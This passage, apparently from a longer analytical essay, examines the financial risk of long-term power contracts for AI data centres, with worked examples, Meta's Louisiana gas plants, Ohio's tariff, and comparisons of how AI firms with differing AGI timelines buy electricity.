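The least disruptive option is to use the power at another site. Contracts that deliver through the grid, like Amazon's at Susquehanna, allow this, but it only helps if the other site needs electricity the company hasn't already bought. Even then, if the market price is $60 per MWh, a company that contracted to pay $110 still pays $50 more for each MWh than it would without the contract.

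A company with no other use for the power can resell it. It keeps paying the plant the contract price, sells the electricity on the wholesale market, and loses the difference if the market price is lower. A virtual PPA has the same result, because the settlement payments continue whether or not the company still has a data centre.

The company can assign the contract to another buyer, but the plant's owner usually has to consent, because the owner and its lenders were relying on the original buyer's credit. The owner may also insist that the original buyer guarantee the payments. The new buyer will want compensation for taking on a price above the market. Paying the owner to terminate the contract costs about as much, since the owner will ask for roughly the income it would lose by selling at market prices.

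With any of these routes, the company loses about the difference between the contract price and the market price on each remaining MWh. It may lose less if the contract caps the termination fee, or if the buyer is a subsidiary whose parent has guaranteed only part of the payments.

### A worked example

The example below uses round numbers for a contract like Microsoft's at Three Mile Island. Every input is an assumption.

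| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 835 MW |
| Average output | 92% of capacity |
| Contract price | $110 per MWh throughout, the low end of Jefferies' estimate |
| Resale price | $60 per MWh throughout |
| Time of exit | After 5 years of a 20-year term |
| Discount rate | 7% a year |

The plant produces about 6.7 million MWh a year (835 × 8,760 × 0.92), so the buyer's annual bill is about $740 million. Reselling the power at $60 per MWh would lose the buyer $50 per MWh, or about $336 million a year. Over 15 years, the losses would total about $5 billion. Discounted at 7% a year, they would be worth about $3.1 billion at the time of exit (the annual loss multiplied by (1 − 1.07^−15) ÷ 0.07, or about 9.1).

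The resale price makes a large difference:

| Resale price per MWh | Annual result | Value at exit of the last 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | Loss of $538 million | Loss of $4.9 billion |
| $60 | Loss of $336 million | Loss of $3.1 billion |
| $90 | Loss of $135 million | Loss of $1.2 billion |
| $110 | None | None |
| $130 | Gain of $135 million | Gain of $1.2 billion |

If nobody would pay anything for the power, the company would lose about $6.7 billion, the full value of the remaining payments. A company that left later would lose less, about $1.4 billion with five years to go and a resale price of $60. Inflation could also reduce the loss. If the resale price started at $60 and rose by 2.5 per cent a year while the contract price stayed flat, the loss over 15 years would fall to about $2.5 billion.

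The resale price depends partly on why the company no longer needs the power. If it lost its customers to a rival, the rival will probably need more electricity, and the price may hold up. If investment in AI collapses everywhere, many companies will be selling power at once, and a price of $30 becomes more plausible. A company that no longer needs the power during a boom, perhaps because it has moved its computing to another region, could make money on the contract.

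### How the loss compares with the cost of a data centre

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth and cost of AI, has modelled a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre owned by an American hyperscaler. *The finances of AI*, by Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier, puts the cost at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts OpenAI's similarly sized Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion.

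Epoch AI spreads the up-front cost over the lives of the servers and buildings, allowing for the cost of capital, and estimates a total cost of about $8.5 billion a year. Servers make up 60 per cent of that. It assumes that the computers draw 71 per cent of their rated power on average, that cooling and other equipment add 14 per cent, and that electricity costs $83.40 per MWh. The data centre would therefore use about 7.1 million MWh a year at a cost of about $590 million, or 7 per cent of the total. At $110 per MWh, the share would be 9 per cent.

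The consultancy McKinsey estimates that power accounts for up to 7.6 per cent of a data centre's capital spending, Axios reports in *When (any) price is right*. This is a different measure, but electricity is still a small part of the cost. Axios suggests this is why technology companies volunteer to pay for their own power.

The result depends heavily on how long the servers last. The table uses Epoch's totals for different lifespans, and the other columns are calculated from those totals.

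| Life of servers | Total annual cost | Electricity's share | Capital cost of one idle month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13 billion | 5% | $1.0 billion |
| Epoch's main case | $8.5 billion | 7% | $630 million |
| 7 years | $7 billion | 8% | $510 million |

The reactor in the worked example would supply about 95 per cent of the electricity that Epoch's data centre uses, so the two are a good match. The unwinding loss of $3.1 billion is enough to pay the data centre's electricity bill for five years at Epoch's price, but it is only about 8 per cent of the cost of building the data centre. A company willing to risk $38 billion on the building and its servers is unlikely to be put off by a possible further loss of that size.

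The risk looks even smaller compared with the cost of delay. In Epoch's main case, a data centre that sits idle for a month waiting for power wastes about $630 million of capital, including about $425 million for the servers alone. Five months of delay would cost about as much as the unwinding loss. Because that loss would come later, it is worth about $2.2 billion when discounted back to the start of deliveries, equal to the cost of about three and a half months of delay.

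A careful company would try to have its servers arrive with the power. A delay would then cost it the profit it would have earned, which outsiders can't estimate well. The comparison also assumes that the contract brings the power sooner. A PPA with a reactor that already supplies the grid may not speed up a data centre's connection. The argument works better for a plant that a utility builds specifically for the data centre, but such a plant can outlast the contract by decades.

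### Meta's gas plants in Louisiana

Unlike an independent plant owner, a regulated utility can pass much of the risk of an unwanted plant to its other customers. One well-documented case involves Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

On 20 August 2025, the Louisiana Public Service Commission voted 4–1 to let Entergy Louisiana build three gas plants for the data centre (*Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session*, 2025). In March 2026, Entergy asked to build seven more for an expansion.

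| | 2025 deal | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants | 3, totalling 2,262 MW | 7, totalling 5,278 MW |
| Cost of the plants | $3.2 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Meta's contract | 15 years | 20 years |
| Share paid off when the contract ends | About half | About three-quarters |
| Status in early December 2026 | Approved | Vote due on 16 December |

The 15-year figure for the 2025 deal comes from Entergy. In the hearing transcript published by the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025), Larry Hand, an Entergy vice-president, said the contract would expire in 2041 and that if Meta didn't renew it, Entergy would have "half paid for generators". At that rate, the generators would take about 30 years to pay off. They may run for longer, since the life of a gas plant often exceeds 30 or even 40 years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Wants to Fast-Track Gas Plants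 for Meta Data Center* (2025).

The need to build quickly explains much of the arrangement. Louisiana normally requires utilities to seek competing offers before they build a plant. Hand told the commission that seeking offers would have added a year, and that Entergy had to move quickly to meet Meta's schedule. On Epoch's figures, leaving a gigawatt of data centre idle for a year would waste about $7.6 billion. The three plants will cost less than half that, $3.2 billion, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure* (2025).

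Meta could therefore have afforded to pay for the plants in full. Expert witnesses for opponents of the deal asked for a 25-year contract, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn’t Want Louisianans to Know How Expensive this Gas Project Could Be*. If Meta's managers had been sure of needing the power until 2050, the longer term would have added little to what they already expected to pay. The 15-year term is weak evidence that they valued the right to leave, since few customers would volunteer for ten more years than their utility required.

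#### What Meta owes if it leaves

Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) describes the protections for other customers in the 2025 deal. Meta's subsidiary, Laidley, must make minimum monthly payments and owes a fee if it terminates early. Credit insurance and guarantees from its parent back these obligations. If Laidley leaves, Entergy must try to get the most value from the spare capacity, and regulators must approve how Entergy uses the fee. Meta also pays directly for several substations and power lines.

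The public version doesn't give the size of the termination fee, so nobody outside the case can compare it with the cost of the plants. The settlement also treats the plants as resources for all of Entergy's customers. If the money Entergy has set aside from Meta's payments runs out, Entergy can ask regulators to let it recover the shortfall from customers.

According to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*, Meta moved the data centre into a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and kept a 20 per cent stake. The venture borrowed $27 billion on terms that allow Meta to walk away from the data centre after four years. Earthjustice, a legal organisation that represents opponents of the gas plants, wanted regulators to investigate, but they declined.

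If Meta left the data centre, Laidley would still owe the minimum payments or the termination fee under its power contract. Customers would lose money only if those payments and the guarantees behind them fell short. But the four-year option is evidence of how far ahead Meta is willing to commit, because the financing suggests a much weaker commitment to the site than the 15-year power contract alone would.

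#### The 2026 proposal

The proposed contract for the expansion is with another Meta subsidiary, Evest. *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks to Entergy’s Customers* (Arbaje, 2026) is the fullest critical account of the contract. Arbaje works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is opposing the plan before regulators.

Arbaje reports that Evest's minimum payments would cover the plants' annual capital costs, Entergy's return on its investment, fixed operating costs, taxes and insurance. The payments would not cover fuel and some related costs, which Entergy would spread across all its customers. One of those related costs, reserving space on gas pipelines, stays the same however much gas the plants burn. If Meta used less electricity than planned, it would pay a smaller share of that cost and other customers would pay more.

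The contract would also end before the plants were paid off. Four would take 20 years to pay off, but the contract would start in 2028, before all four were ready, so about a tenth of their cost would still be unpaid when it ended. The other three would take 32 years. Entergy estimates that the plants and some batteries would be about 75 per cent paid off by the end of the contract. Arbaje estimates the unpaid quarter at about $3.4 billion, though heavy redactions in Entergy's filings make it hard to see exactly how Entergy would divide the costs.

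This happens to be close to the $3.1 billion unwinding loss in the worked example, but Meta wouldn't owe the money. If Meta left on schedule and Entergy found no other use for the plants, the remaining cost would fall on Entergy's other customers or its shareholders. If Meta left early, Entergy could ask regulators to let it keep the plants and charge customers for what was still owed. Arbaje argues that Entergy would have good reason to do so, since it earns a return of about 9.7 per cent on such investments.

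Logan Burke, who runs the Louisiana consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, cites Entergy's Little Gypsy plant as a precedent. Entergy spent about $300 million on converting the plant from gas to coal, then abandoned the project in 2009. It still recovered more than $200 million from customers, she said in WWNO's *Entergy wants to fast-track $21B Meta deal* (2026).

### The reply from Entergy and its regulators

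Entergy's main reply is that it will need new plants in the 2040s anyway. Hand said that by 2041 the regional grid, which covers parts of four states, would have about 17,000 MW of gas plants that were 30 to 40 years old and another 10,000 MW that were over 55. When Entergy applied to build Meta's first three plants, it already planned to add two large gas plants and two smaller ones between 2041 and 2044. If Meta left, Entergy could use the plants built for Meta instead of building those.

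This is a reasonable argument for the 2025 deal, and the rising price of gas plants strengthens it. The first three plants cost about $1.4 million per megawatt, so customers who inherited them half paid for would owe about $0.7 million per megawatt. The seven plants in the 2026 proposal would cost about $2.4 million per megawatt, so even a plant halfway through its life could be a good buy at $0.7 million per megawatt. But it wouldn't be the "gift" Hand called it, because customers would still have to pay the remaining half of its cost.

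The argument is weaker for the 2026 proposal, which would bring the total to 7,540 MW. Arbaje says that is six times the peak demand of New Orleans, and the old plants Entergy could retire to offset the 2025 deal can't also offset this one. Davante Lewis, the commissioner who voted against the 2025 deal, told WWNO that the new deal, unlike the first, has no old plants to offset the risk. He estimated that about 25 per cent of the risk remained with Louisiana customers.

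Hand also doubted that Meta would invest more than $10 billion in Richland Parish and then leave after 15 years. But much of a data centre's cost is in its servers. Even if they last seven years, Meta will have replaced them twice by 2041, so the money it spent on the original ones will be no reason to stay. The buildings and the grid connection would be a better reason.

Entergy and its regulators also say that customers should gain while Meta is there. Hand expected the 2025 deal to raise or lower a typical monthly bill by about a dollar. Foster Campbell, the commissioner who proposed approving it, emphasised jobs in one of the poorest parts of Louisiana and said the settlement's conditions would reduce the risk to other customers. Jean-Paul Coussan, another commissioner, said the effect on those customers would be "very little", according to MarketBeat.

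WBRZ's *State regulators weigh in on Entergy, Meta deal* reports that Entergy promised customers savings of $2.65 billion under the 2026 proposal. Lewis said these would come partly from Meta helping to pay for hurricane damage to the grid. In its testimony to regulators, Entergy calculated a net benefit of about $1.9 billion over 20 years if Meta renews its contract and $991 million if it doesn't. The smaller figure is only about 3.5 per cent of the project's total cost. Arbaje says the estimated cost of powering the part of the data centre covered by the 2025 deal has already risen, from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion in May 2026.

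These figures may not include other costs. Customers will help pay for a $550 million transmission line that the Union of Concerned Scientists says Entergy wouldn't need without Meta. A consultant found that the average bill could rise by $8 or more if Entergy also buys a power plant in Texas (Axios, *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise*, 2026).

Regulators could test Entergy's claims better if they knew how much power Meta will use. An administrative law judge recommended making Meta provide evidence of its demand, but the commission voted 3–1 in August to reject that recommendation (WWNO, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key data center information*, 2026). Meta had argued that the information was unnecessary and could expose it to business risks. *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote on Entergy's Meta gas plants* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that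 opponents asked a judge in December to stop the vote on the seven plants. The opponents say the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public.

A more general reply is that electricity demand will grow even if AI disappoints. The National Governors Association acknowledges that a weaker AI boom could leave utilities with plants they don't need, but it cites a study that attributes only 25 per cent of new demand by 2030 to AI and the rest to sources such as electric heating, vehicles and factories. This is more reassuring for the country as a whole than for one utility building 7,540 MW for a single customer in a state whose population, Burke points out, is shrinking.

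### Minimum payments and exit fees in Ohio

Other utilities have tried to settle the question in advance with a tariff (a standard set of prices and conditions) for data centres. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator ordered the utility AEP Ohio to introduce one. It applies to new data centres larger than 25 MW and covers the cost of the grid equipment that serves them, but not the cost of power plants.

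A data centre may take up to four years to reach its full load and must then stay for at least eight more years, according to the law firm Vorys. According to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*, its payments during the first four years are based on 50, 65, 80 and then 90 per cent of the capacity in its contract. Large customers must pay for at least 85 per cent of their capacity even if they use less, up from 65 per cent under the previous tariff. Utility Dive says the minimum can also depend on the customer's highest demand in the previous 11 months. Customers without strong credit ratings and plenty of cash must put up collateral.

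Suppose a company contracts for 1,000 MW but needs only 400 MW after the first four years. It still pays for 850 MW. Data Center Frontier says a customer can leave between the eighth and twelfth years by giving three years' notice, or leave at once by paying a fee. Vorys puts the fee at three years of minimum payments. A company that left at the end of the eighth year would pay for three years instead of the four remaining. By the tenth year, with two years left, it would pay less by staying.

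The company can't resell unused grid capacity as it could resell electricity, so it recovers none of its payments. But it knows in advance the most it can lose, while its loss on a power purchase agreement depends on the price of power many years ahead.

The regulator treats data centres differently because they bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers don't, according to a passage from its order quoted by EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. A utility with many kinds of customers can cope if one factory closes. If AI demand fell sharply, many of its data centres might cut back together, which could lower the resale price in the worked example.

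Jenifer French, who chairs the Ohio commission, called the tariff "a well-balanced package" that protects other customers while letting data centres thrive (PUCO, 2025). Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff* reported that the state's official consumer advocate supported the settlement behind the tariff, which carries some weight because the advocate's job is to represent households. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, strongly opposed the tariff.

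In Virginia, Dominion Energy's local utility proposed a 14-year minimum term and an exit fee for customers of at least 25 MW whose demand is fairly steady. Utilities chose both this term and the 12-year term in Ohio to limit their own risk, so the terms are poor evidence of how long data-centre owners expect to need power. The industry's opposition in Ohio suggests that some owners would have preferred a looser commitment.

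Even these tariffs leave some risk with other customers, because power lines and substations usually last for decades. A data centre that leaves AEP Ohio after 12 years owes nothing more, and other customers will have to cover the remaining cost unless a new customer wants the connection. A new customer probably would want it if demand were as strong as it was before the tariff, when AEP Ohio had stopped making new agreements with data centres in central Ohio.

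## Do firms that expect faster change buy power differently?

A single power contract is weak evidence of its buyer's view of AI, because leaving one costs a large technology company little compared with its data centres. Comparing buyers may tell us more. If expecting rapid change affects how a company buys power, the companies whose leaders expect it soonest should buy differently from the rest.

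The leaders of seven companies have described the pace they expect:

- Elon Musk of xAI said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in a statement on the Paris AI summit in February 2025, expected AI equal to a whole country of highly intelligent people possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.
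- Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the take-off had started. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was "in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive.
- Sundar Pichai of Google told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive slightly after 2030.
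- Andy Jassy of Amazon told employees in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce within a few years. He gave no date for AGI.
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that companies announcing AGI milestones were gaming benchmarks, and that the real test was economic growth of 10 per cent. In November he spoke of an industrial revolution compressed into 20 or 25 years.

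These statements are a rough measure of belief, because the leaders are predicting different things and some were raising money when they spoke. The managers who negotiate power contracts may also disagree with their leaders. Still, Musk and Amodei clearly have short timelines, Altman and Zuckerberg seem to, and Nadella doesn't.

The table lists the companies roughly in order of how soon their leaders expect major change.

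| Company | Who signs for the power | Main sources | First delivery | Term | Firm or optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | xAI | On-site gas turbines | Already running | No fixed term for turbines it owns | Firm |
| Anthropic | Mostly cloud companies and landlords | Its suppliers' power; its own gas generators | Generators by about 2028 | 3 to 20 years for computing and buildings | Mixed |
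| OpenAI | OpenAI in Georgia; partners elsewhere | Grid power and new gas plants | 2028 in Georgia and Ohio | Secret in Georgia; 20-year lease in Ohio | In Ohio, pays only for completed capacity |
| Meta | Meta and its subsidiaries | Existing reactors, gas, new reactors | From late 2026 | 20 years for nuclear; 15 for its first Louisiana gas plants | Existing reactors firm; most new ones optional |
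| Google | Google, sometimes through a utility | Existing and restarted reactors, wind, solar, new reactors | From 2028 for nuclear | 15 to 25 years for nuclear | Existing reactors firm; most new ones optional |
| Amazon | Amazon | Existing reactors, new reactors | In steps to 2032 at Susquehanna | About 17 to 20 years | Existing reactors firm; new ones optional |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | A restarted reactor, fusion | 2027 | 20 years | Firm if the plant runs |

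### Microsoft and Meta

The closest comparison is between Microsoft and Meta, which both signed 20-year contracts with Constellation due to start in 2027, even though Nadella and Zuckerberg describe the pace of AI very differently. Amazon and Google have since signed 20-year contracts with Constellation too. Since four buyers with different public views of AI agreed to the same contract length with the same seller, that length probably depends more on the seller and its plants than on what the buyers believe.

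However, Microsoft is buying a reactor's electricity, while Meta is buying the clean-energy certificates from Clinton. At an assumed $20 per MWh, Meta would pay about $180 million a year for certificates covering Clinton's output of about 9 million MWh. Microsoft would pay about $740 million a year at $110 per MWh, although its reactor is smaller. A company might accept the smaller bill for 20 years without thinking hard about demand in the 2040s.

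Meta's contracts with Vistra are a better match for Microsoft's, despite the different seller, because they also cover electricity and run for 20 years. Meta announced them in January 2026, about six months after Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight. The company was evidently willing to commit to buying power into the 2040s despite his view.

Meta has also gone further than Microsoft in paying for power that won't arrive until the 2030s, through its early funding for TerraPower and Oklo. If short timelines made companies unwilling to wait for power, we would expect Microsoft to have gone further than Meta.

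### What OpenAI has signed

OpenAI does hold at least one large power contract itself. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) describes a contract with the utility Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts, delivered in phases between 2028 and 2032. That is more power than any of the hyperscalers' contracts with existing reactors provides.

The length of Georgia Power's contract to serve an OpenAI data center is secret. The state's utility regulator could read the contract, but the public version is fully redacted, according to AJC's *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (2026). The regulator's staff were planning to object to the terms until Georgia Power asked for more time to negotiate.

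The staff approved the deal on 26 August. Kann and Swartz (2026) report in *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* that Georgia Power promised not to recover any lost revenue from other customers if OpenAI terminates early. Liz Coyle, who runs the consumer group Georgia Watch, said the letter to commissioners was "full of 'ifs'" that could still let some costs reach other customers. The state's rules allow Georgia Power to require long contracts and minimum bills, so OpenAI has probably accepted both, but outsiders can't tell for how many years.

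OpenAI has left its landlord to arrange the power for a data centre in Pike County, Ohio. It has agreed to lease the data centre for 20 years from SB Energy, which is majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank. The site would eventually supply about 8 gigawatts to computers, excluding cooling and other uses. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely over existing power lines. The rest needs new power plants, including gas, and SB Energy will pay for the grid upgrades. SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build at least 10 gigawatts of generation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (2026).

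OpenAI says it based the lease on its "projected long-term needs" for training models and on growing demand for its products. This is unusually direct evidence of long-term planning by a company whose leader thinks the take-off has begun. But OpenAI starts paying rent on each part of the site only when SB Energy completes it. If construction stopped after the first 800 MW, OpenAI would owe rent on about a tenth of the planned capacity.

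Lenders also wanted more than OpenAI's promise. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* reports that the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to support the value of the first phase. If OpenAI pulled out, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same rent. If it found none, it would try to sell the site, and Nvidia would cover any shortfall in value up to $105 billion. The guarantee covers only completed data centres. Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, and its shares fell 5 per cent when that became known.

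OpenAI's other sites follow a similar pattern. In Michigan, a data centre for Stargate, OpenAI's building programme with Oracle and others, will get its power from the utility DTE under an agreement lasting more than 17 years. Oracle will cover all the energy costs, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle confirms AI data center buildout in Michigan*. OpenAI's use of that electricity therefore depends on its computing contract with Oracle, which may be shorter than the power agreement.

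### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic doesn't appear to hold a long power contract in its own name. It mostly rents computing from companies that have already arranged the electricity, on terms that vary widely:

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Length |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Computing at two data-centre clusters | To May 2029, with 90 days' notice |
| Nscale | 460 MW of computing in West Virginia | 6 years |
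| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts of computing | 10 years |
| TeraWulf | Lease of about 401 MW in Kentucky | 20 years |

The SpaceX and TeraWulf terms come from company filings cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The Nscale terms come from The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the Amazon agreement.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or more than $40 billion if the deal runs its full term, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time, and can count on the capacity for only 90 days.

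xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and powered it with gas turbines to save time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reports that SpaceX now owns xAI and that Anthropic, a competitor, has more than 300 MW of capacity at the site. A company that builds quickly for its own use can therefore recover some of its money by renting to a rival, as long as demand for AI remains strong.

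Anthropic came closest to buying power directly in September 2026. It agreed to pay $3.4 billion to take over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, which should be available within two years, according to Hong (2026) in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*. The Financial Times named Anthropic as the buyer. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers*, but the seller's financial adviser had already announced a $3.4 billion sale to a "frontier AI lab".

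The price is about $2 million per megawatt, between the costs of Entergy's two groups of gas plants for Meta. The total cost of running the generators may be higher, since it is unclear how much of the installation the price covers. But there is no obvious sign that Anthropic paid a large premium for speed. It first considered buying electricity from the seller, then chose the equipment to gain more control, according to Pakistan Times' *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $3.4 Billion Deal to Secure Power* (2026), a second-hand account of the Financial Times' report.

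#### Commitments to 2045

Anthropic's filing for its share sale is the best evidence of how far ahead it plans. Hong reports that the company has committed to spend $900.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. It expects to spend about half, $451.6 billion, before 2030 and most of the rest from then through 2045. That averages about $139 billion a year from October 2026 through 2029, and about $28 billion a year from 2030 through 2045.

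AI chips last only a few years, so Anthropic has no reason to contract now for the chips it will use in 2038. Buildings and power equipment last much longer and probably make up much of what it has committed to for later years. The four-fifths drop in its commitments after 2029 therefore doesn't mean it expects demand to fall by that much.

Anthropic explains the difference in similar terms. It says in the filing that data centres take longer to arrange than chips but make up less of the cost, so it can secure them early and buy the chips when its needs are "more certain". Although Anthropic expects AGI soon, it gives an ordinary business reason for signing long leases, which would also suit a company that had no idea when AGI would arrive.

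### Do short timelines favour speed?

Companies that expect faster change should be willing to pay more, or accept worse terms, to get power sooner. xAI seems to have done so. It used gas turbines to open a 140 MW data centre in 122 days (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). It has also bought $2 billion of mobile turbines, according to a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting (LB.ua, 2026, *FT*). A Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, will run entirely off the grid on 210 gas generators.

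The three AI developers also differ from the hyperscalers on nuclear power. Pendleton and Schuessler list the nuclear agreements of six technology companies: the four hyperscalers, Oracle and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't on the list, except that OpenAI's partners in Stargate envisage powering part of it with small reactors. One would expect this of companies that see little value in electricity arriving after 2030.

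But the hyperscalers are also in a hurry. Meta's data centre in El Paso, Texas, includes a proposed 366 MW gas plant made up of 813 small generators, according to *Mapping the Shadow Grid* (Haider and Burch, 2026), a report from the research arm of the venture capital firm Contrary. Microsoft and Amazon are pursuing on-site gas too. Haider and Burch estimate that an AI data centre earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, so each month of delay costs close to $1 billion per gigawatt in revenue, whatever the company thinks about AGI.

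The AI developers don't avoid long terms or late delivery either. OpenAI will still be waiting for some of its power in Georgia in 2032. It also has a 20-year lease in Ohio, and Anthropic has one in Kentucky. They seem to rely more than the hyperscalers on gas and on other firms' power contracts, but they aren't consistently choosing shorter commitments.

### Other reasons the companies differ

Creditworthiness explains much of the difference in who signs. Lenders will trust Microsoft to keep paying for 20 years, but OpenAI needed Nvidia's help with its Ohio lease. Similarly, Nvidia is reportedly taking the data-centre lease behind Anthropic's $35 billion deal with the cloud company Lambda, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal*.

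A company's age and existing sites also affect how it buys power. Amazon has other sites in the region that could use Susquehanna's power. OpenAI and Anthropic rented computing from cloud companies as they grew and had few sites of their own to supply, so a 20-year contract for 1,000 MW would have been much riskier for them.

Climate targets may explain why hyperscalers prefer nuclear power, and therefore why their contracts are long. A company that wants carbon-free electricity around the clock has few options apart from nuclear plants, whose owners usually ask for about 20 years. A company without such a target can buy a gas generator, which has no contract term. This could explain most of the difference between the hyperscalers and xAI, even if their timelines are the same.

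There is good evidence, such as Meta's Clinton deal, that the targets affect what the hyperscalers buy. Google signed contracts for about 4 gigawatts in the first two months of 2026, mostly for wind, solar and storage, according to S&P Global (2026). A company that cared only about speed and reliability would probably have bought more gas. xAI, by contrast, installed turbines in Memphis that reportedly lacked pollution controls.

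All the companies face political pressure to supply their own power. In February 2026 the White House said Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI would pledge to do so. Anthropic promised that month to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also promised to work to bring new generation online and, until that was running, to cover the effect of its demand on other customers' prices (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*). Anthropic may have made its September generator purchase as much to meet that pledge as to get power quickly.

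OpenAI published a broader set of pledges on 5 November 2026, two days after voters across the country backed candidates who wanted to restrict data centres. Bass (2026) reported in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* that the company said it had planned the announcement before the results. OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its electricity and to provide financial guarantees before major spending begins, in case a project shrinks or fails. The pledges apply to future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres*. They do not cover the Ohio site, which SB Energy will own, although OpenAI has made separate promises there.

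### Why seven companies aren't enough

Seven companies are too few to show whether beliefs about AI affect how firms buy power. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI turned out to be the only three that put speed first. The chance of picking exactly those three at random from the seven is 1 in 35, but that wouldn't show that short timelines were the reason. These are also the three youngest companies, with the fewest established sites and the greatest need for outside money, and the result would support each of those explanations equally well.

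Meta is the most useful case because its leader expects superintelligence soon, and it also has the wealth and existing data centres of a hyperscaler. It buys power much as Amazon and Google do, whereas it should buy as the AI developers do if beliefs mattered most. That suggests wealth and existing sites matter more than timelines, but Meta is only one company, and Zuckerberg's letter gave no date for superintelligence.

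## Are 20-year contracts consistent with expecting radical change within a few years?

Comparing seven companies can't settle how beliefs about AI affect power contracts. Another approach is to ask whether a company that expects AI to bring radical change within a few years should sign a 20-year contract. If it should refuse, the signed contracts are evidence that the buyers don't expect such change that soon. If it should sign anyway, the contracts reveal little about what the buyers expect.

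### Why the two seem to conflict

A 20-year contract can seem inconsistent with expecting radical change within a few years, because most of its term falls after that change. By then, AI might have designed much better chips or reactors, or governments might have taken over the industry. The contract also ties up money that could buy chips now, when being ahead in AI would matter most.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic why the company wasn't buying far more computing power if he expected such radical change so soon. Amodei thought there was about an even chance that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. He also found it hard to imagine that AI revenue wouldn't reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

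Amodei replied that a company can be right about the technology and still go bankrupt if it misjudges when revenue will arrive. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. On that trend it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. It therefore buys less computing than its best guess of revenue would justify and accepts that it may have to turn customers away.

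Patel complained that Anthropic commits too little for a company with short timelines, while the complaint about 20-year power contracts is that the buyers commit for too long. Both complaints assume that a company should plan for the future it thinks most likely. Amodei plans for a range of futures, and a power contract should also be judged by how it would turn out across a range of futures.

### What five futures would do to a contract

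The examples below again use the illustrative 20-year contract for 835 MW (about 6.7 million MWh a year) at $110 per MWh.

#### AI raises demand for power

In Patel and Dean's explosive-growth scenario, AI alone would use about 8,600 TWh in 2036, twice the 4,300 TWh that all American power plants are assumed to generate today. That figure already accounts for their assumption that chips will keep becoming more efficient. Every $10 rise in the market price would add about $67 million a year to the contract's value.

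Economists who study explosive growth have mostly left electricity out. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects growth, notes that electricity supply could limit computing in ways it doesn't fully capture. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that enough energy will be available. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers physical limits and finds them very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century, since energy use could rise a thousandfold or more before reaching them. Even if that is right, a five-year shortage could make a power contract very valuable without stopping growth.

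*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) comes closest to an estimate. It uses government tables of what each American industry buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work. Once fully automated, the economy could double its output about every year. Electricity generation would grow more slowly at first because power plants need so much capital, taking about four years to double and another two to double again. Meanwhile, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell.

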